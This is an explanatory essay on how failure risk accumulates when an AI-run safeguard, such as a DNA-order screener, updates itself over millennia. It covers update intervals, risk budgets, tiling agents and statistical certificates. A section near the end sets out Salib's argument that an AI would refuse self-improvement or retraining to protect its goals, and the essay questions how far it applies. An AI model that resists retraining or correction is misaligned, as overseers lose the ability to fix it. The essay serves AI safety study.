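# Cumulative failure in an AI-run safeguard that updates itself for thousands of years

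## The question, and how small risks add up

An AI-run safeguard is a system that AI operates and maintains, and that prevents a catastrophe for as long as it keeps working. Nobody has built one. An example would be a system that screens every order for synthetic DNA and blocks those that could yield a pandemic agent. It would have to do this for as long as anyone can place an order, which could be thousands of years. For comparison, writing is only about five thousand years old.

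Such a system could not stay as it was on its first day. Its chips wear out, and the factories that made them close. As biology advances, its original list of dangerous sequences becomes outdated, and people who want to get past it learn how it behaves. *Decay* is the rise in a part's failure risk when it is left unchanged, either because it wears out or because the world around it changes. The remedy is to *update* the safeguard, which means changing its own software, models or hardware. But an update can introduce a *flaw*, a fault that will make the safeguard fail unless something finds and removes it.

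So the safeguard repeatedly faces a risk from changing and a risk from standing still. A catastrophe in year 6,000 is still a catastrophe even if nothing went wrong before it, so the measure that matters is the *cumulative failure probability*, the chance that the safeguard fails at least once during the period it has to cover. The question is whether a safeguard can go through thousands of updates and keep that probability under a stated limit.

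### The survival product

Start with the simplest case. Each update has the same chance p of introducing a flaw, nothing catches flaws, and every flaw ends in failure. The safeguard survives one update with probability 1 − p. If the result of one update has no bearing on the next, it survives two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

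F = 1 − (1 − p)^N

There is a handier form for small p. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very close to −p, which makes (1 − p)^N very close to e^(−pN), and so

F ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

F now depends only on pN, the expected number of flaws over the whole run. While pN is well below 1, F is roughly equal to it, so ten times as many updates means roughly ten times the risk. When pN reaches 1, F is about 63%. At pN = 10, the safeguard has less than one chance in 20,000 of still working.

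| Chance of a flaw per update (p) | 1,000 updates | 10,000 updates | 1,000,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Even if the chance p that any one update is bad is only 1 in 10,000, a safeguard that goes through 10,000 updates is more likely to fail than not. To keep the total risk to 1% over those updates, p has to be about 1 in a million. Over a million updates, it has to be about 1 in 100 million.

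### Independence

The step from one update to N relied on *independence*, the assumption that a clean record so far doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the next update. This is a strong assumption, and dropping it can change the answer enormously.

Suppose one of a hundred safeguards of the same make has a defective update tool that spoils every update, the other ninety-nine have perfect tools, and nobody knows which safeguard is which. Any given update then has a 1% chance of being flawed, yet after a million updates each, only one safeguard has failed. If each update had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, all hundred would have failed, nearly all of them within the first five hundred updates.

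Whether or not the flaws are independent, the cumulative failure probability is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound) and at least the largest of them. For 10,000 updates with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each, it could therefore be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%. The 63% in the table assumes that the flaws are independent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first put the question sharply in 2012. He wrote that an AI which modifies itself must not have an independent chance of warping its goals at each modification, because over a billion modifications any such chance adds up to near certainty. This is true unless the chance per modification is extremely small. Over a billion modifications, a chance of one in a trillion each gives a total risk of 0.1%, but one in a billion gives 63%, and one in 100 million gives 99.995%.

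A year later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduced a paper based on work with Herreshoff and on MIRI workshops. It concerned "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of successors very like themselves, with the same goals. Suppose such an agent tests each proposed change on a set of sample problems and adopts it if the average score is good. Each test could miss a fatal flaw, and these risks accumulate as in the table. Yudkowsky therefore considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could affect how the system represents its goals. A mathematical proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof adds no significant risk that the first did not already carry. In the case of the hundred safeguards, proof is meant to replace the repeated risks with a single one, that the axioms are unsound.

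Yudkowsky limited the argument to changes made inside a computer chip, a nearly deterministic environment, at least in the early stages of the system's development. The paper only partly solved the logical difficulties it raised, and it left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself. Others soon disputed the premise, arguing that flaws in successive versions need not be independent and that a later version may repair an earlier one.

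### Risk per year and risk in total

Updates happen one at a time, but decay is continuous, so the model also needs a measure of risk per unit of time. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failure per year, given that failure has not yet happened. If it stays constant at h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), which is the earlier formula with years in place of updates. If it varies, the sum of the hazard rate over those years replaces hT.

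Any long-lasting risk can therefore be described in two ways, which can leave very different impressions. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) calls them *period risk*, the chance of catastrophe in each century, say, and *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole interval. The survival product again links the two, with centuries in place of updates. Thorstad was criticizing a claim by Nick Bostrom about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or its prospects are permanently ruined. Bostrom had argued that reducing this risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming Earth stays habitable for another billion years.

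To have even a 1 in 100 million chance (a millionth of a percentage point) of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk per century of under 2 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million; the formula gives 1.8.) Many of the writers Thorstad was answering put the risk in the present century at 15 to 20%. From there, a gain that looks tiny over a billion years requires cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000. Thorstad concluded that period risk, here the risk per century, is the better measure because it does not make huge changes look small and it keeps attention on nearby centuries, the only ones that people alive now can do much about.

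The calculation assumes the same risk in every century, and readers objected to that. In the comments on Eevee and Thorstad (2023), *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, a forum version of the argument, Joe Benton thought it quite possible that humanity is in a short dangerous period before a much longer, safer one. In that case, cutting the risk now would keep most of its value. Thorstad replied that predicting a fall in risk requires an argument, since technology is usually said to drive the risk and is advancing fast.

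An AI-run safeguard would be one attempt to make the hazard rate fall and keep it down, so its designers cannot adopt Thorstad's preference for period risk. They choose an update policy for the whole run at the start, and that choice determines the total risk. Thorstad's warning about appearances still applies, because a target of 1% over 10,000 years sounds modest but allows an average hazard of only about one in a million per year.

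Toby Ord gave the best-known argument for keeping risk so low for so long in *The Precipice* (2020). He uses *existential security* for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Cutting the risk to 1% per century would be a great improvement on most current estimates, but humanity would then last only another hundred centuries on average, a small part of the time it might otherwise have. Ord therefore proposes to keep lowering the risk. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity's chance of surviving forever is a little over 90%.

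### Two meanings of "bounded"

Ord's example points to an ambiguity in the word "bounded". Over a fixed horizon, a risk is bounded if the cumulative probability of failure stays under a stated limit. A constant hazard can meet that condition if it is small enough. For example, a hazard of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about a 1% chance of failure over a trillion years.

If the updates never end and flaws are independent, the chance of failure approaches 1 for any constant p above zero, because pN grows without limit. For the total chance of failure to stay below some limit under 1 forever, the chances for each update must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord's shrink by a tenth each time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a steeper series, in which each error allowance is half the one before.

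Recent theoretical work on self-improving AI uses the endless sense. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a safety gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, can let a system keep improving forever while its cumulative risk stays bounded. Risk counts as bounded if the gate's rates of *false acceptance* (its chance, at each step, of accepting an unsafe change) have a finite sum. Scrivens also requires the gate to keep accepting good changes forever, since a gate that rejects everything is perfectly safe but useless.

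If the risks at each step have a finite sum, the chance of never approving an unsafe change is above zero, but it may be well below 99%. One of Scrivens's illustrations spreads a total risk of 1.0 over a million steps. If every proposed change were unsafe, a gate that used this full allowance would have about a 63% chance of approving at least one. For a safeguard that must not fail, a claim that the total risk is bounded therefore needs to state the bound.

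### An example with fixed numbers

One set of illustrative figures makes the rest of the argument easier to follow. They keep the arithmetic simple but are not measurements, and whether real updates could be this reliable is an open question.

- The safeguard has to work for 10,000 years.
- The cumulative failure probability over that time may be at most 1%.
- One update in 10,000 introduces a flaw, independently of the others.
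- The hazard from decay is zero just after an update and grows by 0.0001 per year for each year since. One year after an update it stands at 0.01% per year, and a century after, at 1% per year.

Suppose first that the safeguard never updates. The hazard after t years is 0.0001 × t, and the accumulated hazard over T years is 0.00005 × T². The chance of failure passes the 1% target after about 14 years and reaches one half after about 118. By the end of the first millennium the accumulated hazard is 50, and the safeguard has almost no chance of having survived.

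Now suppose it updates every year. With 10,000 updates at a 1 in 10,000 risk each, pN = 1, and the flaws alone bring the cumulative failure probability to 63%, before counting any decay between updates.

Updating less often lowers that figure. If one update in 10,000 has a flaw, staying within an allowance of 1% limits the safeguard to about a hundred updates in 10,000 years, or one per century. But a part left alone for a century accumulates a decay hazard of 0.5, so the safeguard would have a 39% chance of failing before its first update.

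## Choosing which updates to make and how often

In the example, yearly updates introduce too many flaws, and updating once a century leaves too much time for decay. A short calculation gives the best interval, which lies in between. The calculation only needs to count updates that carry a lasting risk, and many do not.

### Restoring and changing updates

A *restoring update* returns a part to a stored reference state. For instance, if a stray particle flips a bit in the screening program, the safeguard can copy the original back, compare the two bit by bit, and copy again if they differ. Suppose one copy in a thousand comes out wrong and the comparison misses one wrong copy in a billion. Then one restoring update in a trillion leaves an error, and the chance of any error across a million such updates is about one in a million.

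A *changing update* gives the safeguard new behaviour. If biologists discover a new family of toxins, the program has to start blocking sequences that it used to let through. No stored version behaves that way, so engineers cannot check the new version by exact comparison. They can test it on many sample orders, and they may be able to prove that it has certain properties, but a flaw that escapes both checks will stay in the safeguard. The flaw chance p therefore applies to changing updates, and a designer should try to make fewer of them.

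The reference state could contain a flaw, but restoring it a million times repeats that flaw without adding new ones, so the risk counts only once. Error-correcting codes can protect the stored reference from damage. A more practical worry is that work on one part can disturb another. The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) describes a Gulfstream jet that lost its airspeed readings after taking off in icing weather, following a visit to the maintenance shop. After landing, the pilots found that both circuit breakers for the airspeed probe heaters had tripped, and the shop may have neglected to reset them. An update therefore counts as restoring only if the comparison with the reference state covers everything the update could have touched.

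Hardware is harder to classify. A new chip from the same production line can do exactly what the old one did, but once the factory closes, the replacement is a new design that can't be compared exactly with the old chip. Designers can reduce this problem by writing the safeguard's software for a very simple imaginary computer with a short, fixed specification. Each new generation of chips then only has to implement that specification.

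AI components that learn on the job raise a similar problem, because everything they learn changes them a little. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which asks whether AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years. For tasks that need little memory, they suggest frequently resetting the AI to a well-tested state, so each reset is a restoring update. For tasks that need a new skill, they suggest looking for the smallest change to a trusted system that provides it, then testing the result thoroughly. They accept that constantly resetting every system would make it impossible to act competently in the world.

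Restoring updates can deal with wear, but they don't help when the world has changed. For example, a perfectly restored list of dangerous sequences would still be out of date if new ones had emerged. Changing updates have to deal with this kind of decay.

### The interval with the lowest hazard

Let p be the chance that a changing update introduces a flaw, a the yearly growth of the decay hazard, and t the number of years between updates. The safeguard makes 1/t updates per year, so flaws contribute p/t to the yearly hazard. Decay starts at zero after each update and reaches a × t just before the next one, so it contributes a × t/2 on average. The average hazard is

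h = p/t + at/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to t is zero, −p/t² + a/2 = 0, which gives

best interval: t = √(2p/a)

lowest hazard: h = √(2pa)

At this interval the two terms are equal, so flaws and decay contribute half the risk each.

In the example, p and a are both 0.0001, so the best interval between updates is √2 years, or about 1.4, and the lowest hazard is about 0.00014 per year. Over 10,000 years the safeguard makes about 7,000 updates and has a 76% chance of failing.

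| Interval | Updates in 10,000 years | Accumulated hazard from flaws | Accumulated hazard from decay | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 120,000 | 12 | 0.04 | 99.999% |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 1.4 years | about 7,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 100 years | 100 | 0.01 | 50 | almost 100% |

Updating at twice or half the rate given by the formula raises the hazard by only 25%, so small errors in the interval matter little. Updating at the best interval raises the safeguard's median life, the time by which it has an even chance of having failed, from 118 years without updates to about 4,900. But no interval comes close to the target of a 1% chance of failure.

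Nuclear plants face the same trade-off when they regularly test standby equipment, such as emergency diesel generators, which can break down without anyone noticing. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) counts a test as worthwhile if it detects more risk than it causes. With a constant failure rate λ and a test every T years, equipment is broken for a fraction λT/2 of the time on average, so the risk from undetected failures grows with the interval. But a test can itself shut down the reactor, wear out the generator or leave a valve in the wrong position.

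### Why better updates help so slowly

The 1% target allows a hazard of about one in a million per year, about 1/140 of the lowest hazard the example can reach. That lowest hazard is proportional to the square root of p, so p has to fall by a factor of 140², or about 20,000, until only one update in 200 million introduces a flaw. The best interval between updates also becomes 140 times shorter, about three and a half days, so the safeguard makes a million updates.

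p has to fall so far because better updates help mainly by making it safe to update more often, and every extra update carries its own chance of a flaw. If updates became perfect but the safeguard kept its old interval of 1.4 years, decay between updates would still give it a 51% chance of failing.

In the formula, slowing decay works just as well as making updates more reliable. If a falls by a factor of 20,000 and p stays at 1 in 10,000, the safeguard needs one update every 200 years, or 50 in all, and meets the 1% target. If p and a each fall by a factor of 140, it meets the target at the original interval. Since nobody knows how to make updates that fail only one time in 200 million, a designer would probably want to reduce both p and a.

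Restoring updates are one way to reduce a. If wear accounts for 99% of the growth in the decay hazard, and restoring updates remove that wear at negligible risk, then a is 100 times lower for the changing updates. The best interval between changing updates grows to 14 years, about 700 of them are enough, and the chance of failure drops from 76% to 13%. The cumulative hazard falls only tenfold because it is proportional to the square root of a.

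### Where the square root comes from

The square-root law also appears in computing. Supercomputers periodically save their work, because a crash destroys everything since the last save. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of a formula that John Young published in 1974. If a save takes T_s and crashes occur every T_f on average, the interval that wastes the least time is √(2T_f T_s). A machine that crashes once a day and needs five minutes to save should save every two hours. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the waste is smallest when the time spent saving equals the work lost to crashes. Similarly, flaws and decay are equal at the best interval for the safeguard.

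A supercomputer crash comes, on average, halfway between two saves, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes that this is true whatever the statistical pattern of crashes. The lost work therefore grows in proportion to the interval between saves. We assume that a safeguard's losses from decay also grow in proportion to the interval between updates, but this might be wrong.

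If the decay hazard grew with the square of the time since the last update, the lowest hazard would be proportional to p to the power 2/3. Reducing it by a factor of 140 would then require a flaw chance about 1,700 times lower, instead of 20,000 times lower. If the hazard did not grow with age at all, updates would only add flaws, and the best policy would be to make none. Many machine parts don't become more likely to fail with age. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines reported in 1978, according to AIN, that 89% of the aircraft items they analyzed had no wear-out zone, meaning no age after which failure became more likely. Another 5% became steadily more likely to fail without a clear wear-out zone, and 6% showed pronounced wear-out. It is unclear how far this applies to a safeguard, because a screening program becomes outdated as the world changes even if its chips don't age.

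The law also assumes that every update resets decay to zero. *Imperfect maintenance* models drop that assumption, and *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment* (2024) describes two of them. In one, each round of maintenance removes a fixed share of the equipment's total age. In the other, each round removes a share of only the age gained since the previous one, and later rounds never remove the rest.

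Over 10,000 years, it matters greatly whether each update reduces the safeguard's total age or only the age gained since the last update. Suppose each update removes 99% of that age. If this applies to total age, the leftover never exceeds about 1% of one interval and hardly matters. If it applies only to newly gained age, the leftover reaches 100 years by the end and the cumulative hazard reaches 50, so the safeguard would almost certainly have failed long before. A safeguard that updates itself for millennia therefore needs an occasional update that also removes the age earlier updates left behind.

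Finally, the update model assumes that p and a stay constant. *Modeling, Minimizing and Managing the Risk of Fatigue for Mechanical Components* (2016), which calculates service intervals for gas turbines, assumes constant operating conditions, regular service and a single kind of service that makes the turbine as good as new. An operator can roughly arrange this for a turbine, but nobody can hold biology or the skill of attackers constant for 10,000 years. Like the survival product, the update model also assumes that flaws are independent and that every flaw ends in failure. With a system for rolling back bad updates, some flaws would not end in failure. This would lower the effective value of p and shorten the best interval between updates.

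### Fixed schedules and updates on demand

*Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) lists several ways to time maintenance. An operator can wait until something breaks (run-to-failure) or service it at fixed intervals, regardless of failures in between. Under *age replacement*, the operator replaces a part when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first, and measures the next interval from that replacement. Ideally, maintenance would happen just before each failure, but failures are hard to predict.

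Run-to-failure is unacceptable for the whole safeguard, though it may suit one disk among many copies. Age replacement avoids replacing parts that are nearly new, and applied to the whole safeguard, it gives the same model. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the standard formula for its long-run cost. If failure costs 1 and a planned replacement costs p, the formula reduces to p/t + at/2 for short intervals. According to the same paper, operators often replace computing hardware because newer chips do more work per watt, not because the old ones have worn out. For a safeguard, such replacements would add changing updates without reducing decay, so its designers should keep the older chips and accept a higher electricity bill.

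Experience with aircraft suggests that fixed schedules often lead to too much maintenance. According to the pilots' association AOPA, a team under C. H. Waddington studied British bombers in the Second World War that were serviced every 50 flying hours. Unscheduled repairs jumped after each service and then declined until the next, so the team recommended longer intervals. In *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Daniele Scarpazza and Joseph Hutter examined accidents in small aircraft from 2008 to 2024. They found that risk was 33.8% above the baseline in the first hour after an inspection and stayed higher for at least 31 hours. The comparison leaves out the failures that inspections prevented, so it does not show that aircraft would be safer without inspections.

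The alternative is to update only when monitoring detects a need. Suppose that the world changes in a way that matters once a decade on average, and that the safeguard's monitor misses one such change in 10,000. Every missed change ends in failure, and every detected one leads immediately to an update with the usual 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. Over 10,000 years there are about 1,000 such changes, each with a total risk of 2 in 10,000, so the chance of failure is about 18%. If the changes come at rate r and the monitor misses a fraction m of them, the hazard is

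h = r(p + m)

This formula has no square root. To meet the 1% target, p and m each have to fall by a factor of 20, which is far easier than a factor of 20,000.

If the monitor misses one change in 100, the expected number of missed changes is 10, and the safeguard almost certainly fails. The most dangerous changes may also be the ones nobody thought to monitor. Aircraft makers can learn what to look for by studying a whole fleet. According to AIN, Textron Aviation used fleet data and some engineering changes to extend one inspection interval from 12 months to 18 on its newest version of an existing jet. A single safeguard has no fleet to learn from and may not survive its first informative failure. Its operators could add a scheduled update to address needs the monitor missed, but this would introduce some extra flaws.

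### Many small updates or a few large ones

So far p has been the same for every update, however much it changes. In reality, a update that covers a century of new biology is probably riskier than one that covers a month. Suppose that every update carries a fixed risk c, from restarting the system or installing the wrong file, plus a risk b for each year's worth of change. The hazard becomes

h = c/t + b + at/2

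The waste in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* has this same form, with a constant term that does not depend on the interval t, so no choice of interval can reduce that term. If a year's worth of change carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 years of change carry a risk of about 10%, whether the safeguard makes the changes daily or once a century.

The fixed risk c favours a few large updates. Small updates are easier to check, and when one goes wrong there are fewer changes to search for the cause. But they come more often, which leaves less time to notice a flaw before the next one. Saxena and colleagues found that when supercomputer errors take a long time to detect, the best interval between saves is at least as long as the detection time. Similarly, an update every three and a half days would make sense only if the safeguard could usually find a flaw within that time.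 If risk grows faster than the size of the update, for example because changes made together interact in ways that are hard to test, small updates are better.

Neither choice removes b. To do that, the safeguard has to need less change.

### Could the updates come to an end?

The safeguard needs changing updates because the world changes, so it would stop needing them if the world stopped changing in ways that affect it. Suppose this happens after 200 years, and restoring updates handle all wear from then on. At the best interval, the first 200 years carry a risk of about 2.8%, and the remaining 9,800 add no risk. To meet the 1% target, p would have to be only eight times lower, about 1 in 80,000, with an update every six months.

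The change could also slow down gradually. If *a* halved every century and the safeguard lengthened the intervals between updates to match, its total risk would be about 4%, even over an endless future. With *p* constant, the total risk stays finite only if *a* falls faster than the inverse square of time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to think that change could end. One is *technological maturity*, the point at which people have invented all major technologies. Forethought argues that new technologies have often changed what societies value, and that this would stop once there were no more to invent. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard against engineered pathogens, since attackers would eventually run out of new tools. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider a society that deliberately halts its own progress. Continual learning is the main reason its AI systems might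 drift, and such a society would need little of it. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

However, their claim is about what is feasible for an institution with uncontested military and economic power. A screening system for DNA orders would have no authority to stop biologists' research. Even after all major technologies exist, people could keep trying new combinations of them, and a safeguard that never changes gives them a fixed target to study. The authors acknowledge that AI systems acting in the real world have to keep learning facts and adapting to local circumstances. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they also cannot rule out every source of drift.

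They discuss other possible disruptions, such as alien civilizations and unexpected physical events, but these matter mostly over billions of years. Natural disasters matter on a timescale closer to the example's. Ord's estimate, which they cite, puts natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, the risk would add up to 1% over 10,000 years, which is the safeguard's entire allowance. They expect, however, that a well-prepared AI civilization could survive such events.

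Even a nearly settled world may be too risky. If the hazard in the last 9,800 years were one in a million per year instead of zero, it would use up almost the whole 1% by itself. The designers would also have to decide when to stop updating, and if they stopped too early, decay would resume without anyone having planned for it. Letting the monitor decide would be safer, because changing updates could then become rarer as the need for them falls and start again if the world changes.

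### Would an AI refuse to update itself?

These policies assume that the AI running the safeguard goes along with changing updates. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a reason to doubt it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. (He uses such words metaphorically, for systems that act as if they had reasons.)

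The standard argument for worrying about more capable AI is that training can give a system goals its makers did not intend, and a more capable system with different goals is dangerous to them. Salib argues that an AI faces the same danger when it makes its own successor. In his example, an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor is now a powerful rival to the first AI for resources. Salib concludes that an AI should wait to train a successor until it can reliably pass on its own goals. He thinks that recognizing this danger is easier than self-improvement, and that self-improvement is easier than solving the alignment problem, so a capable AI would probably refuse to improve itself for some time.

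Salib does not discuss maintenance, and his argument hardly applies to restoring updates. He does warn that exact copies of an AI could become competitors if each one cares about the metal that it bends itself. But a restored component replaces the damaged one, and a goal such as "no order for a pandemic agent goes through" does not depend on which copy blocks the order. He also considers it relatively low-risk for an AI to improve only its hardware, although a large increase in speed could produce new priorities. Replacing a worn chip with an identical one does not increase speed.

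A changing update, such as retraining the screening system to recognize new toxins, is the kind of training that Salib has in mind. It could alter the system's goals even if it were meant only to keep up with biology. For these updates, his argument amounts to a claim that *p* is large. It doesn't give a value for *a*, because an AI that turns down an improvement stays as capable as it was, while a safeguard that turns down maintenance gets worse at its job.

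If each retraining had a 1 in 10 chance of corrupting the safeguard's goals, a thousand times the risk in the example, the best interval under the formula would still be about 45 years. The median life would be about 150 years, against 118 without any updates, so refusing to update would be a mistake but not a very serious one. At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, refusal would cut the median life from about 4,900 years to 118. An AI that cared about the safeguard's purpose would therefore have reason to demand strong evidence before each changing update, and to accept the update once waiting became riskier than updating. On Salib's own account, the reason to refuse disappears once the AI can reliably align its successors.

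## Dividing a risk budget over an open-ended series of updates

Whatever update policy the designers choose, each update that changes the safeguard uses up part of its 1% limit. This limit is the *risk budget*, the total failure probability that the designers permit across all updates. If they know there will be 7,000 updates, they can simply give each one 1/7,000 of the budget. But more updates may be needed if the safeguard has to last longer than 10,000 years or biology changes faster than expected. The designers therefore need to divide the budget so that the total risk stays within it however many updates there are.

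### When an endless series can be safe

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances that the first, second, third and later updates introduce a fatal flaw. Suppose that the updates are independent and that each of these risks is below 1. The chance of never failing is then the endless product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

This product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The proof has two halves.

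Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the chance of surviving N updates is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_N)). As N grows, the sum in the exponent grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

If the sum is finite, then from some update onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half. By the union bound, the safeguard has a better than even chance of surviving all of those remaining updates. Only finitely many updates come before them, and the safeguard has some chance above zero of surviving each. The chance of never failing is the product of these finitely many positive numbers, so it is above zero.

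The next table shows how fast the risks have to shrink. The first update has a 1% risk in every row, and the rows differ only in the risks of later updates.

| Risk of the nth update | Chance of failure within 7,000 updates | Within 1 million | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 (constant) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1/(100n) | 9% | 13% | 100% |
| 1/(100n²) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The sum of 1/n has no limit, so failure is eventually certain in the middle row. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of failure reaches one half only after about 10^30 updates. A safeguard that had made one update every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^18. Over any period a designer could plan for, the size of the sum by the end of that period matters more than whether the infinite series converges.

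By the union bound, if the risks of all the updates add up to 1%, the chance of ever failing is at most 1%, whether or not the updates are independent. Without independence, however, an infinite sum of risks doesn't make failure certain. In the case of the hundred safeguards, one of which has a defective update tool, every update carries a 1% risk and the sum is infinite, yet ninety-nine of the safeguards never fail.

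Designers lose almost nothing by not assuming that failures are independent. If the risks of the individual updates add up to 1% and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.995%. Assuming independence would let designers raise each risk by only about half a percent of its size, which is too small a gain to justify relying on a doubtful assumption.

### Why would the risks fall?

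The finite-sum condition is no reason to expect the risks to shrink. Readers argued about this in 2013, in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One reader told Yudkowsky that the chance of failure need not be tiny at every modification, since it could fall from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001 and so on, for a total under 2% (it comes to about 1.1%). The reader expected something like this by default, and compared it to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and then settled into fairly reliable growth.

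Another participant asked why independent risks would fall in this way. The risks might fall if long periods separated the modifications and humanity or lesser AIs solved many problems for the system in the meantime. The participant thought that so much outside help and so much time were both implausible, and that nobody could know enough about either to put numbers on the risks.

A safeguard does have the time, because in the example more than a year passes between updates, and the people and systems that check them can improve for millennia. The point about numbers is harder to answer. A planner can write down any falling series of risks, but the plan is useless unless something makes the actual risks follow it.

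Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or that it could. He suggested using a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. His idea was to balance every possible step towards failure with a possible step away from it. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked which quantity Steinhardt meant.

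Benja Fallenstein, who was also working on the tiling problem, gave an example. A civilization controls a share X of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1, and can never recover if X reaches 0. Suppose it has a strategy that keeps the expected value of X at any later date at or above its present value. Since X can't exceed 1, its expected value at that date can't exceed the chance that it is still above 0. The chance of surviving is therefore at least the present value of X, so a civilization that starts with 99% of the resources has at least a 99% chance of lasting forever. For an AI, some measure of its quality would take the place of the resources.

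To see how this differs from the survival product, suppose a safeguard's quality starts at 0.99 and each update is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.01, until it reaches 0 or 1. Half of all updates do harm, yet the safeguard's quality has a 99% chance of ending at 1 and a 1% chance of ending at 0.

The difficulty is that once quality reaches 1, it can't go any higher, so the condition rules out any later drop, and every update from then on has to be perfect. Fallenstein objected that the proposal mostly restated the problem, since it described a system with a good chance of never failing but didn't explain how to build one. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can suggest approaches. For example, a system could take a risk only if it expected to learn enough from it to lower its later risks. Yudkowsky still could not see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. He argued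 that testing provides them only when every case is an independent draw from the same distribution, so any change of context breaks them. Steinhardt pointed out that some statistical tests don't need that assumption.

Proof would remove the need for shrinking risks, but it faces a logical obstacle. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry, an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, stops an agent from proving this in general about successors that use the same axioms. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched the first basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected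 utility.

### Certificates in place of proofs

A *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised in September 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate.

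The system may develop a candidate update by any method. It then freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test procedure, and runs both versions on the same fresh test cases. Each version scores between 0 and 1 on each case, so the difference between their scores is between −1 and 1. The candidate replaces the current version only if there is strong enough evidence that its true average score is higher. Accepting a candidate whose true average is equal or lower counts as a false acceptance.

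"Strong enough" depends on an allowance α, which the system has to fix before it sees any test results. The certificate is valid if, given everything that has happened so far, a candidate that is no better would pass with probability at most α.

One way to build such a test is as a series of bets on the candidate. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a fixed fraction of its current total on each case. With a stake of 20%, a case that only the candidate gets right multiplies the total by 1.2, a case that only the current version gets right multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the total does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can check the total after every case and accept the candidate as soon as the total reaches 1/α. With an allowance of 1.4 in a million, the total must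 reach about 700,000 units.

This is Fallenstein's argument with the direction reversed, so Steinhardt's martingale turned out to be useful, though it tracks the evidence for an update rather than the quality of the AI. Steinhardt was also right about independence, since the test only requires that, if the candidate is no better, the expected difference on the next case is zero or less, given the earlier cases. Yudkowsky's worry about context remains, because the test cases still have to represent what the system will face. Wu and colleagues accept that a change in the distribution of cases needs a new argument. They also report that a 2026 framework by Biswa Sengupta, which builds on theirs, does not prove safety when a system's own evolution shifts the distribution.

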